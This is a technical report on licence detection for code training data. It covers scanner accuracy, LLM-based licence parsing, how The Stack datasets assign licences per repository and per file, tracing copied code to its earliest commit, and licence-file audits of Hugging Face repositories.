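Xu and colleagues say that about 2% of the files involve substantive changes. That figure includes the files that contain several licences, all of which may be standard. Excluding those files leaves 87 (1.5%) with altered or custom terms. The rate may be higher among less popular packages.

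Small edits to a standard licence can greatly change what it allows. The licence of mkl, a package of mathematical routines, resembles the permissive BSD-3-Clause licence but prohibits modification and derivative works, which makes it proprietary. The licence of usd-core, a package for 3D graphics, copies Apache-2.0 except for its section on trademarks. In 11 of the 18 altered licences, the change was an added exception, which often relaxes the terms. A scanner that matched all of these to their nearest standard licence would report some as more permissive than they are and others as more restrictive.

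Xu and colleagues also used winnowing, with the same formula as World of Code, but their scores were different. The median similarity to the closest standard text was 0.90, and only 5% of files scored above 0.96, whereas most matches in World of Code's data scored above 0.95. The files differ, and details such as the window size may differ too. A threshold of 85% that works on one collection therefore needs to be rechecked before it is used on another. With a median of 0.90, many harmless PyPI files lie close to that threshold.

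A custom licence presents a different difficulty because the scanner's library has no correct entry for it. The developers of scancode-analyzer simulated this by removing a licence from ScanCode's library and scanning its text. According to scancode-analyzer's *License Detection Issue Types*, ScanCode typically matches only fragments of such a text, usually in the approximate step. Several partial matches in one file are therefore a useful sign that a person should read it.

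Even a correctly identified licence may need interpretation. ScanCode LicenseDB gives each licence a category such as permissive or copyleft, and describes the category as the best judgement of its curators. It does not approve licences or recommend them for use.

### Language models as licence readers

A language model can state what a licence permits even if the licence is in no library. Xu and colleagues built LV-Parser, which combines a model with conventional text comparison. They split 63 standard licences into 3,510 sentences and recorded what each sentence does, such as granting patent rights or requiring attribution. For each new file, LV-Parser finds the most similar standard licence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, it reuses the recorded meanings of sentences that are identical in both texts and sends only the others to the model. Otherwise, the model analyses every sentence. Where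 the recorded meaning and the model's answer conflict, the tool adopts the more restrictive reading.

The test set contained 74 licences, of which 54 had altered or custom terms and 20 were standard licences from outside the 63. Two researchers annotated each licence on 15 points. LV-Parser averaged 0.936 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while the same model averaged 0.894 when given the full text without the comparison. The improvement shows that the standard texts help, although the test was small and the researchers who designed the tool also wrote the reference answers.

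Results were weaker than the average on some of the points that matter most to an auditor. One is whether the licence grants copyright permission explicitly, grants it ambiguously, places the work in the public domain or is proprietary. LV-Parser chose the right category for 76% of the licences, and the model alone for 64%. Most of the mistakes confused explicit with ambiguous permission, which Xu and colleagues say did not affect whether they judged two licences compatible. Another point is whether the licence limits the use of the software, as 38 of the 74 do. LV-Parser and the model alone each found 78% of these limits on average. Missing about a fifth of them is a serious gap if the aim is to find terms such as a ban on commercial use.

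Other models did nearly as well within LV-Parser. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.901, and Qwen3-14B, a small model with downloadable weights, averaged 0.895. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better. Some disagreement with the human annotators would remain, because the correct answer is uncertain. For example, the licence of the audio package encodec states that patent rights "are not licensed" under it, and LV-Parser classified this as an explicit refusal. The annotators recorded patents as not mentioned, reasoning that most licences probably grant some patent rights by implication, though there is little case law on this. Many lawyers would find the model's reading at least as natural.

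Conventional scanners are still useful for comparing files with standard licence texts. A model used alone would have to process millions of identical copies of the MIT licence. Letting a scanner handle the close matches and passing only the remaining files to a model would take less computation. A person could then check any restrictions the model reports.

### The cost of scanning

Apertis, a Linux distribution that was considering a change of scanner, describes ScanCode in its *scancode evaluation* as more accurate but slower than licensecheck, an older program that relies on regular expressions. Apertis takes this judgement from ScanCode's own website, so it is not an independent measurement.

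Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues allowed ScanCode up to two minutes per file, though most licence files are short and need much less. At an assumed average of one second per file, one processor core would need 79 days to scan the 6.9 million files in the Software Heritage dataset. At the same speed, 10,000 cores would need about 23 days to scan the 20 billion source files in the full archive. These totals would be far higher if ScanCode had to read every copy of a blob.

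LV-Parser made an average of 42 language model calls per licence, compared with 59 for the model alone. At 42 calls per file, 6.9 million files would require about 290 million calls. The real number would be lower because most files in a large collection are close copies, which leave few sentences for the model to read, whereas nearly three quarters of the test licences had altered or custom terms.

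## Assigning a licence to every source file in a training corpus

A scanner's result applies to the file it has read, usually a LICENSE or a README, but a code model trains mainly on the source files around it. Many of those files name no licence, so corpus builders need a rule for deciding which files each licence covers. The main public example is The Stack, a series of code datasets started by BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The researchers made one licence decision per repository for version 1, then switched in version 2 to one per file, based on where the licence files sit in the folder tree.

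### Version 1: one decision per repository

For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories. For 26.4 million of these they took the licence from GHArchive, a project that records public activity on GitHub, including the licence if the owner has set one through the website. For the rest they used go-license-detector, the program that measures similarity by counting changed words. For each file that might contain a licence, it suggests one or more licences, each with a confidence value. They accepted a repository only if, for every such file, the suggestion with the highest confidence was on their list of permissive licences.

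They found no licence for 82% of the repositories and left those out too. Of the 29.6 terabytes of code they had collected in 30 popular languages, 3.1 terabytes passed the filter.

A single licence decision for a whole repository is too coarse when the owner has copied in somebody else's library. If the detector finds the library's GPL text, the owner's permissively licensed code is excluded from the corpus along with the library. If the detector misses that text, the GPL library enters the corpus labelled as permissive.

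The same file can also occur in several repositories with different licences. The 137 million repositories held 51.8 billion files, of which only 5.3 billion were distinct, so each distinct file occurred about ten times on average. Kocetkov and colleagues kept a file if at least one of its repositories had a permissive licence. This rule keeps MIT files that someone has copied into a GPL project, but the researchers acknowledge that it also admits GPL files that someone has wrongly copied into an MIT project. If a GPL file occurs in ten repositories, and each has an independent 2% chance of having a permissive licence by mistake, the file has an 18% chance of entering the corpus. If the programmer in Jane Doe's case had copied her file unaltered, the rule would have admitted it even with her own GPL repository in the collection.

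### The weak copyleft mistake

Kocetkov and colleagues' first list of permissive licences had 19 SPDX identifiers, but five of them belonged to the Mozilla Public License (MPL), the Eclipse Public License (EPL) and the Lesser GPL (LGPL), which are *weak copyleft* licences. These require people who distribute a modified version of the licensed files or library to share it on the same terms, but they don't extend this duty to a larger program that only uses the library. The researchers learned of the mistake after finishing their experiments. They removed the weak copyleft files from the dataset but didn't repeat the experiments, because such code made up less than 0.5% of the Python subset.

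The corrected release of BigCode's *The Stack*, version 1.1, uses a list of 193 licences from the Blue Oak Council, a group of lawyers who rate permissive licences. The longer list increased the total amount of permissive code, but the amount fell by about 5% in Go and by 16% in Haskell. Weak copyleft licences may therefore have been much more common in some languages than in Python, and the 0.5% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole dataset.

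The mistake was in the list that sorted these licences, so it could have happened even if the detector had identified every one correctly. Builders can easily correct such mistakes if they have stored a licence identifier for each file or repository, rather than only the label "permissive", because they can then sort again without rescanning.

### Version 2: passing licences down the folder tree

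For The Stack v2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) started from Software Heritage's archive instead of downloading the repositories themselves. They took the latest commit on the main branch of each GitHub repository. As before, they first looked for a licence in GHArchive, but it was missing for 96.93% of the repositories. In those repositories, they searched for licence files by name and ran ScanCode on the matches.

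Their name pattern is broader than the one behind the Software Heritage licence dataset. It matches LICENSE-MIT, MIT.txt and gpl.txt, which the older pattern misses, and it also matches README files. It doesn't match LICENSING, which the older pattern does, or package manifests such as package.json. Nor does it match ordinary source files, unless they have a name like license.py, so ScanCode never reads the notices at the top of most source files.

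Lozhkov and colleagues then passed each detected licence to all files with the same base path as the licence file. Hugging Face spells out this rule in its description of version 3, which it says follows the same method. A licence file in the top folder covers the whole repository, and one in `src/lib/` covers only that folder and the folders inside it. If a source file falls under several licence files, it receives all of their licences. Put together, the two descriptions give this procedure:

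```
for each repository:
    if GHArchive gives a licence:
        assign it to every file
    otherwise:
        for each file whose name suggests licence information:
            run ScanCode on it
            discard results that are not licences
            add the rest to every file in the same folder or below

for each source file:
    no licence assigned                -> unlicensed      (keep)
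    only permissive licences assigned  -> permissive      (keep)
    any other licence assigned         -> non-permissive  (exclude)
```

The researchers discard results such as contributor agreements and warranty disclaimers. Otherwise, a stray "warranty disclaimer" label from ScanCode could lead them to classify an MIT-licensed project as non-permissive.

The permissive list combines the Blue Oak Council's list with the licences that ScanCode categorises as permissive or public domain, so it is broader than the list for version 1.1. For example, it includes the JSON licence, even though that licence restricts use.

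### A worked example

Suppose a small repository contains these files, and GHArchive has no licence for it:

```
LICENSE                  the MIT text
src/app.py               no header
src/sort.c               header: SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-2.0-only
vendor/zipper/COPYING    the text of GPL version 3
vendor/zipper/zip.c      no header
```

The owner wrote app.py, copied sort.c from another project, and put a GPL library called zipper in the folder "vendor", a usual place for other people's code. ScanCode reads LICENSE and COPYING, and the procedure gives the following results:

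| File | Licences assigned | Class | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/app.py | MIT | Permissive | Correct |
| src/sort.c | MIT | Permissive | Wrong, since the header names the GPL |
| vendor/zipper/zip.c | MIT, GPL-3.0-only | Non-permissive | Right class, but MIT doesn't apply |

The corpus would thus contain one GPL file with an MIT label. It would contain two such files if the owner had copied zip.c without its COPYING file, because only the MIT licence in the top folder would apply to it. Labelling would also be worse if GHArchive had recorded the repository as MIT, since every file would get that label and ScanCode would never read COPYING.

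Merging the licences can also lead the builders to exclude permissively licensed files. If the project were under the GPL and the library under MIT, zip.c would receive both licences and the builders would exclude it, although anyone may reuse it under the MIT terms. A notice file in the top folder that lists the licences of bundled components can cause many more exclusions, because any copyleft licence it lists is assigned to every file in the repository.

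The result is harder to predict for projects that offer a choice between MIT and the GPL, because a merged list doesn't show whether the licences are alternatives. Hugging Face describes a file as permissive if it has a permissive licence and no "conflicting" non-permissive one. That wording might allow for a choice of licences, but Hugging Face doesn't explain in the description how the program would recognise one.

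The builders could label all three files in the example correctly by using the licence in each file's header first, then the nearest licence file, and then the licence in the top folder. This would require them to scan every source file. The nearest licence file can also be the wrong one to use, for instance if it applies only to a font in the same folder.

### Files with no licence

The biggest change in version 2 was that Lozhkov and colleagues kept the unlicensed files. Version 1 excluded repositories with no detected licence, so a missed licence made the corpus smaller but not less permissive. In version 2, a missed licence lets the code in. If the example repository had no LICENSE file, sort.c would count as unlicensed and stay in the corpus, even though its first line names the GPL.

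The researchers say they left out code under commercial licences because they assumed its creators did not want commercial use. They left out copyleft code because they were unsure how its community felt about training and because there was relatively little of it. They give no reason in that passage for keeping unlicensed code.

The most likely reason is quantity, because more than four fifths of the repositories in version 1 had no detected licence. Kocetkov and colleagues had also found that the permissive filter made models worse. They trained small models on Python code with near-duplicates removed and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model trained on permissive code solved 37%, and the model trained on code from all repositories solved 44%. In 32 popular languages, the deduplicated code grew from 876 gigabytes in version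 1 to 6,457 in version 2, although a newer and larger source also contributed.

The resulting rule is hard to defend as a measure of permission, because the builders exclude GPL code, which everyone may copy and modify on certain conditions, but include unlicensed code, which comes with almost no permissions. The rule makes more sense as a guess about who would object, since people who choose copyleft have said how they want others to use their work. People who publish code without a licence may not have considered licensing, or may have left the licence out on purpose.

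Lozhkov and colleagues let developers opt out by asking for their code to be removed. The researchers announced on the social network X that a training run was coming. Developers could look up their repositories with a tool called "Am I in the Stack" and send a request by 20 November 2023. The researchers removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, which took 22,066 files out of the source code dataset, or about one in 30,000. Most of the developers probably never heard of the dataset, so the small number of requests doesn't show general consent.

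The researchers also published the SWHID of every source file, an identifier that anyone can use to retrieve the exact file from Software Heritage and check its header. An auditor who did this for sort.c would find the GPL notice immediately. Doing it for hundreds of millions of files is much harder, and Lozhkov and colleagues concede that tracing code by SWHID will be difficult for most developers who build on the dataset.

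Neither measure gives anyone permission to use the code. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on the dataset's Hugging Face page, a user argues that code with no licence is "all rights reserved" and that copying it is an obvious copyright violation. The user adds that even the permissive licences require attribution, which the dataset doesn't preserve. The user is right that default copyright applies when a licence is missing, and an opt-out doesn't change that. But the violation isn't obvious, because fair use or another exception may cover the copying. If none does, the builders have no licence that permits them to copy these files, whereas for MIT files they could at least try to meet the licence's conditions.

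The Stack's terms of use, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *HuggingFace The Stack TOS 2023-07*, require users to follow the original licence of each file. This is little help for files without a licence.

### Version 3 in 2026

In 2026, Hugging Face released The Stack v3, built from its own crawl of GitHub, completed in August 2025. The training version contains 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories. The licence procedure is largely the same as in version 2 but uses newer versions of the tools. The dataset still includes unlicensed files. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article, warns readers about these files and describes the automatic labels as error-prone.

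Version 2 consisted of identifiers, so users had to fetch the files from Software Heritage. Version 3 includes the text of the files, which makes it easier to use and audit. But Hugging Face itself therefore distributes copies of unlicensed code, which is harder to justify without the owners' permission than publishing a list of identifiers.

Each file now comes with its path, its commit, its class and the licences that ScanCode found. According to Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full*, the full corpus also has the class label, so users who want only permissive code can filter out the unlicensed files. Another label marks files that appear to be third-party code. An auditor could start with those, because the licence in the top folder is least reliable for code that the owner didn't write.

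Some mistakes can't be found from the dataset alone. Hugging Face excludes non-permissive files even from the full corpus, so an auditor can't compare a file labelled MIT with a GPL original. The dataset also has only one snapshot of each repository, without its history. When several files are near-duplicates, the training version keeps the one from the repository with the most stars, then the most forks. It considers a permissive licence and an earlier creation date only to break ties. It therefore keeps a popular copy, with the copy's licence label, over an obscure original.

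### How later corpora inherit the labels

Few builders of later corpora repeat the licence detection. Kandpal and colleagues took most of the source code in the Common Pile from version 2 of The Stack and relied on its licence labels. They kept only the openly licensed part, which excludes unlicensed files. According to the subset's page, Common Pile's *Stack V2*, they kept a repository with several detected licences only if every licence was on the Blue Oak Council's list.

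If they applied that rule to whole repositories, the example repository would be excluded because of the GPL library, including app.py. Without the vendor folder, the only detected licence would be MIT, and sort.c would enter the Common Pile as openly licensed code. A later filter that uses only the inherited labels can't catch this mistake, because those labels don't include the GPL notice.

The labels in The Stack also fall short of the standard that Kandpal and colleagues set for other sources, which is that licence information should come from the copyright holder. The labels come from whoever put the licence file in the repository, who is usually the copyright holder for the repository owner's own code but often isn't for copied code. The Common Pile records a licence for each document, so an auditor can at least see which label the builders relied on.

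Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) present MixtureVitae, a training dataset of 211 billion tokens, 12.6% of which comes from version 1 of The Stack. They sort their sources into tiers by legal risk and put this code in the second tier, below material with explicit open licences. The code ranks lower because its permissive labels come from rules applied to whole repositories, which leaves some uncertainty about individual files. Users can see the risk from the tier, but the tier is the same for every file, including those with a clear MIT header.

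Nguyen and colleagues also describe The Stack as governed by OpenRAIL-M, a licence that restricts use, but the dataset's own terms refer users to the licence of each file. BigCode released its StarCoder models under a licence of that name, so Nguyen and colleagues may have confused the models' licence with the dataset's terms.

Corrections and opt-outs don't automatically reach datasets derived from The Stack. Anyone who copied version 1.0 before the correction would still have MPL and LGPL code labelled as permissive. Kocetkov and colleagues addressed this by requiring people who download The Stack to use the most recent allowed version, but a dataset built from an older version doesn't change until its maintainers update it. An auditor therefore needs to know which release of The Stack a corpus was built from, and should compare the corpus's files with the current release to find those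 that BigCode has since removed.

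## Checking where copied code first appeared

A scanner can read a LICENSE file correctly and still report the wrong licence for the code beside it, because the repository's owner may have copied that code from a project with different terms. If the repository doesn't record those terms, an auditor has to find the original project.

The provenance information in a corpus may not show where copied code first appeared. BigCode supplies such information with each file, according to Hugging Face's *the stack dedup*, but it records where the builders found the file. When a file occurred in several permissive repositories, Kocetkov and colleagues listed only the one that came first alphabetically.

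### Tracing a file to its earliest commit

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used World of Code to look for the origins of the files in version 2 of The Stack. The check has four steps:

1. Compute the file's Git hash, which is the SHA-1 of the word "blob", the file's size, a zero byte and the content.
2. Look up every project with a commit that contains this blob. World of Code treats a project and its forks as one project, so a fork doesn't count as a separate copy.
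3. Sort the projects by the date of that commit and take the earliest.
4. Compare this project with the one named in the corpus. If they differ, compare the licence of the earliest project with the label in the corpus.

*Beyond Dependencies* (2024) gives the third step as a formula. If t_b(P) is the time when project P first committed blob b, the originating project is

P_o(b) = argmin_P t_b(P)

that is, the project for which this time is smallest. Suppose the programmer in Jane Doe's case had copied her file without changing it. World of Code would list her project with a date in 2020 and the copy with a date in 2022. The check would pick hers and set its GPL against the MIT label.

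The Stack v2 is easy to check in this way because its SWHIDs already contain the Git hashes. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the SWHIDs identify each file's content, directory, commit and repository snapshot. Outsiders can't do this check if a developer keeps its training data secret.

### What the check found in The Stack v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus ran the check on two lists of files. They call one the full dataset. The other is a smaller version that covers 17 programming languages and that BigCode had filtered and deduplicated more heavily. In the table, each row covers a subset of the files in the row above, and the percentages are shares of the whole list.

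| Blobs | Full | Share | Smaller | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 582,933,549 | 100% | 87,175,702 | 100% |
| Found in several projects | 90,303,809 | 15.49% | 9,848,987 | 11.30% |
| Earliest project differs from the recorded one | 60,871,173 | 10.44% | 6,084,285 | 6.98% |
| Licence finding differs too | 22,460,445 | 3.85% | 1,665,996 | 1.91% |
| Earliest project has a restrictive licence | 2,892,595 | 0.50% | 285,991 | 0.33% |

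The paper reports most of these results as shares of the previous group, which gives much larger numbers. Of the blobs in several projects, 67.41% have an earliest project that differs from the recorded one. (One summary line prints 64.41%, but the counts support 67.41%.) Of those, 36.90% have a different licence finding, and 12.88% of these trace to a restrictive licence, meaning a non-permissive one such as the GPL. Multiplying 15.49%, 67.41%, 36.90% and 12.88% gives 0.5%, which is the relevant figure for the amount of code with restrictive origins in the corpus. The larger percentages describe the same files, but show how unreliable the recorded project is for a copied file.

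Jahanshahi and Mockus call the mismatched origins "misidentified", but a high mismatch rate is unsurprising. If a file occurs in three projects and the dataset's builders pick one without regard to date, they will pick a later copy two times out of three.

The smaller list should have been a subset of the full one, but the two overlapped by only 26%. The drop from 0.50% to 0.33% is therefore weak evidence that deduplication removes files with restrictive origins.

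The 22.5 million blobs with different licence findings fall into four groups:

| Label in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest project | Full | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10,257,891 | 721,920 |
| None | Permissive | 9,309,959 | 658,085 |
| None | Restrictive | 1,868,500 | 193,358 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 | 92,633 |

The second group is favourable because its files may come with a permission that the corpus doesn't record. The third matters to anyone who trains on the whole corpus, but a user who keeps only permissive files will drop it. The fourth group, about 0.18% of the full list, is the one that matters to that user, since it includes any GPL files that someone has republished under MIT.

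The first group is ten times as large and harder to interpret. If the earliest project really had no licence, its owner had not given anyone permission to republish the code under MIT. But World of Code's search misses most COPYING files, and COPYING is the traditional name for the licence file in GPL projects, so some of these 10 million blobs probably come from copyleft projects and are missing from the 0.5%.

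The comparison also uses broad licence categories, so a file that moved from one author's MIT project to another's Apache-2.0 project counts as a match because both licences are permissive. Anyone who relied on the label would credit the wrong person and might leave out the notice the first author required.

### When the earliest commit is misleading

A programmer who backdates a commit can make a copy look older than its original. This can also happen without deceit. If a team distributes a library as archive files for years and then moves it to Git in a single commit, copies already in other Git projects will appear to come first. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that rewriting a project's Git history can also obscure where a blob came from.

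*The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) describes a second kind of date stored in the Software Heritage archive, the time at which it crawled each repository. A programmer can't backdate a crawl, but the crawl date shows only that the file was public by then. The crawler may have reached a popular copy years before an obscure original. If the two kinds of date put the projects in a different order, an auditor can treat the file as doubtful.

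The first public copy may not be the original, because it may have been copied from a textbook or a company's private code. Some files have no single origin. For example, any two programmers who create an empty file get the same hash. An author may also legitimately publish one file in two projects under different licences. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, found that the same account owned both projects in about 1.5% of the pairs they studied. The true share of same-author pairs is probably higher, because many authors publish under more than one account or through an organisation.

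Even when the check identifies the right origin, the licence of the earliest project may not cover the file. A GPL project may have been the first to commit a library whose author had already released it under MIT on a website. The check would then report a restrictive origin for a permissively licensed file. This could be common, since Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study by Wolter and colleagues which found that about half the GitHub projects had a main licence that did not reflect all the licences inside.

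Some of these errors raise the 0.5% and others lower it. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 commits by hand for a separate analysis of bug fixes, but they report no manual check of the origins. The accuracy of this stage is therefore unknown, so the 2.9 million blobs are best treated as a list of files to investigate.

### An earlier check against copyleft repositories

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, looked for copyleft code in training datasets without tracing its history. They collected 35 million code files from GitHub repositories under GPL version 2, GPL version 3 or the Affero GPL, downloading up to 10,000 repositories per programming language. They hashed these files and 514 million files from six training datasets, and counted the dataset files that exactly matched one of the copyleft files. They also searched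 any comment that began within the first 20 characters of a dataset file for the wording of the same licences.

| Dataset | Files (millions) | Exact copy in a copyleft repository | Copyleft licence in the header |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 262.7 | 6.14% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | 28.8 | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | 18.0 | 22.80% | 4.56% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 | 14.34% | 15.21% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 | 4.81% | 6.56% |
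| CodeClippy | 71.1 | 11.24% | 3.97% |

Only the builders of The Stack and RedPajama said they had restricted their code to permissive licences. The 6.14% for The Stack v1 is about twelve times the 0.5% that Jahanshahi and Mockus's counts give for version 2. Part of the gap may come from differences between the versions, but the two methods also measure different things. A GPL project may lawfully include MIT files, and Katzy and colleagues' test counts each of these as an overlap. They acknowledge that a duplicate alone doesn't show that anyone violated a licence. They describe their count as a lower bound, which is true for duplicated files but not for violations. The results for GitHub-Code also suggest that overlap is a poor measure of licence filtering, since this dataset openly includes copyleft code and still has the lowest rate.

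The header test gives stronger evidence because it relies on the file itself. It would catch sort.c in the earlier example, whose first line names the GPL. It found about 2.07 million such files in The Stack v1, which shows how many files a single licence decision for each repository can miss. Some may be false positives, because searching for a licence's name doesn't distinguish a required licence from an optional one. For example, older versions of the JavaScript library jQuery had a header that offered users either MIT or the GPL.

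Katzy and colleagues also counted 11 million headers that restrict copying without naming one of these copyleft licences. Their search phrases included "confidential" and "please do not share", but also "following conditions are met", which is standard wording in the permissive BSD licences. The 11 million must therefore include many files that anyone may reuse.

### Edited copies

Katzy and colleagues point out that an exact hash fails to match a copy even if the only change is indentation reduced from four spaces to two. The real copy in Doe's case lacks her notice, so the origin check would also miss it and treat it as a new file that first appeared in the MIT project. The method is therefore especially likely to miss the files that are most likely to mislead an auditor.

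An auditor can sometimes get round this by checking the version history. World of Code records the old and new blob for each change to a file. If the programmer first committed Doe's file unaltered and deleted the notice later, an auditor could go back one version and find a blob with the same hash as hers. Jahanshahi and Mockus used these pairs to find bug fixes rather than origins. In their sample of the full list, 36% of the blobs had an earlier version, so this check would not work for most of them.

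An auditor can instead compare the content, removing comments and spacing from every file before hashing it. This would make Doe's file and the copy identical again. If the programmer had also renamed some functions, the auditor would need *near-duplicate matching*, which scores how much two files have in common. Winnowing can do this for code as well as for licence texts.

A high similarity score doesn't prove copying, because two similar files may be independent versions of a common algorithm. Katzy and colleagues used only exact matches for this reason. The auditor also has to decide which file came first, using the same doubtful dates as before.

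Other methods compare the structure of programs. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) describes "software bertillonage", named after an early system for identifying people by their body measurements. Davies and colleagues used it to trace Java classes by their names, fields, methods and inheritance, which usually stay the same when the code is reformatted.

Dataset builders already run near-duplicate matching on whole training corpora, though mostly for other purposes. *The Heap* (2025) collects code under non-permissive licences for testing language models, and removes exact and near-duplicates of files in other datasets so that the models will not have seen the test material. An auditor could run the same comparison but keep the matches, since those are the files that need checking. In The Stack v3, Hugging Face lists a near-duplicate cluster for each file,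 so a user can look for clusters with conflicting licence labels. Because the corpus leaves out files labelled as GPL, this can reveal only conflicts between permissive and unlicensed copies.

### Copying across all public code

*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* extends the origin check from one corpus to all of World of Code. Jahanshahi and colleagues linked the project that first committed each blob to every project that committed it later, which produced about 1.8 billion pairs of projects. In 212 million pairs, the later project had copied at least ten blobs. They compared the licences in each pair and rated 39.4% of these 212 million as high risk for non-compliance.

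The 39.4% figure is the share of copying rated high risk, not the share that breaks a licence. The researchers rated any copying from an unlicensed project as high risk, and judging by a sample they drew, about nine tenths of the high-risk pairs are of this kind. In about 35 million of the 82 million high-risk pairs, neither project had a detected licence. All of these pairs are affected by World of Code's failure to detect licences in COPYING and README files. Copying from GPL projects into projects with incompatible terms accounts for less than a tenth of the high-risk total.

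Companies often track other people's code through *dependencies*, the packages that a program's developers list as required. Jahanshahi and colleagues looked for declared dependencies in 57,341 high-risk pairs and found them in only 2.43%. An auditor who relied on dependency lists would miss nearly all of this copying.

### CodeCommons

Through its CodeCommons project, Software Heritage is building tools for tracing code. According to Software Heritage's *CodeCommons* (2025), the French government funds the project, and the academic partners are in France and Italy. Besides the large ScanCode run, the plans include methods for finding similar code among billions of files and an "attribution graph" that links source files to their original repositories, authors and discussions. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2020) had already developed a way to track provenance across the archive on ordinary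 hardware and to add new files as they arrive.

Software Heritage announced CodeCommons in February 2025 as a two-year project. That October, Software Heritage's director, Di Cosmo (2025), gave its length as 30 months. By May 2026, *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (Di Cosmo, 2026) gave it as 32 months, with a budget of five million euros, and reported first prototypes of a search for code with similar meaning. It also listed "who is the real owner of a source code file?" among the questions that make reuse difficult, so the project had not solved the problem that the origin check is meant to address.

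The project was still active in late September 2026, when its members met in Paris. Nesbitt, who spoke at the meeting, puts the archive at about 30 billion source files from 445 million origins (*Software Heritage Identifiers*, 2026). The archive also preserves repositories that are no longer online (*Art in Humanity's Code*, 2026), so an auditor may be able to find an original that its owner has deleted from GitHub.

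To test the archive's coverage, Nesbitt looked up about 7,000 repositories behind widely used packages. The archive had the latest commit for 71.3% of them and an older snapshot for 95.1% of the rest. Tracing origins depends more on older history than on the latest commit, so missing recent commits are less of a problem for this purpose. However, the test covered only widely used packages, and Jahanshahi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that much copied code comes from small, little-known projects. The archive's coverage of those may be worse.

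## Scanning dataset repositories for licence files

Datasets and models on Hugging Face are stored in repositories of files, much like code on GitHub, so an auditor can search them for licence files. Jewitt and colleagues did so with filename patterns and ScanCode. Among datasets labelled with a permissive licence, they found the full licence text in only 3.5%. The main reason is probably the way Hugging Face records licences, and how much the missing text matters is open to dispute.

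### Choosing the repositories

The researchers began with the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They kept models with at least one "like" and added the models these were built from. They then dropped every model with no training dataset listed in its own metadata or an ancestor's. To find software that uses the remaining models, they searched Python files on GitHub for the models' names, parsed each file to check that it loads the model, and discarded repositories without a star. This left 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications, each part of at least one complete chain from dataset to model to application.

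The file audit covered only chains in which the dataset, the model and the application were all labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. Every dataset in the sample therefore has documented users. Licensing practices may be different for the many datasets that nobody has linked to a model.

### Patterns, threshold and results

The filename pattern extends Zacchiroli's pattern for the Software Heritage dataset with words such as "legal", "terms", "citation", "dataset_license" and "datasheet". The search also includes every README and every file in a folder with a name like "licenses" or "legal", up to 300 megabytes per file. A file called LICENSE-MIT in the top folder still doesn't match.

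ScanCode then read the selected files. Jewitt and colleagues counted a licence text as present if a file contained at least 90% of it, a threshold they took from research on detecting copied code. For a licence of 170 words, up to 17 words could be missing. Additions don't lower this percentage, so a standard text with an extra restriction could pass. For example, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) mentions models from Kimi and Mistral under a "Modified MIT License" whose changes make it neither MIT nor open source. Uploaders usually label these models "other", which would have kept them out of the audit.

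The researchers called a repository *compliant* if it had both the licence text and at least one copyright notice naming a rights holder.

| Permissively labelled items | Total | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 items from 15 well-known publishers, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, only seven had both elements. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a popular dataset of human preferences, has an MIT label but no MIT text. The conversation dataset oasst1 includes the Apache text but names no copyright holder.

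The contrast with applications is partly a product of the method. The researchers took licence labels for datasets and models from the hub's metadata, but for applications they used ScanCode's reading of the files. An application with no licence in its files therefore could not be in the permissive group, which almost guaranteed a high rate of licence texts among applications. A fairer comparison uses all 38,518 items, whatever their labels. The gap is still very wide, with a LICENSE file in 60.2% of applications, 6.6% of models and 3.5% of datasets.

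### Why the text is missing

The licence label on Hugging Face is a *tag*, a line such as `license: mit` at the top of the README file. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* explains that the site displays the licence on the dataset's page if the uploader uses one of its standard keywords. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that uploaders of models can pick the licence from a dropdown menu and visitors can filter by it. The hub has also checked the tag against a fixed list. A user reports in the forum post *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?* that it rejected an upload because "llama3.1" was not yet an accepted value. But the audit's results show that the hub accepts repositories with a valid tag and no licence text.

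GitHub uses a program called Licensee to read a repository's LICENSE file and derive the licence label from it, according to its licensing guide. An owner who wants the label therefore has to add the file, whereas Hugging Face can display a label without one.

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that this difference in design explains the difference in habits. Their data fit this explanation, since the licence information was in the README for 984 of the 1,015 datasets and in a LICENSE file for only 30. They did not test it, for instance by checking whether the same people add licence files on GitHub and omit them on Hugging Face, but it is the most natural explanation for such a large gap.

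The search had to include README files. Although 36 datasets had a full licence text, only 30 had their licence information in a LICENSE file, so at least six must keep the text somewhere else.

### What the coverage test measured

A search by filename could have missed licence texts in files with unusual names. To estimate how often this happened, Jewitt and colleagues ran ScanCode on every file in a sample of 1,089 repositories and compared the licences it found with those found in only the files selected by name.

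| Licences found by the filename search | Datasets (345) | Models (364) | Applications (380) | All (1,089) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of those in the full scan | 85.8% | 72.8% | 48.9% | 68.6% |
| Some of them | 12.8% | 25.0% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
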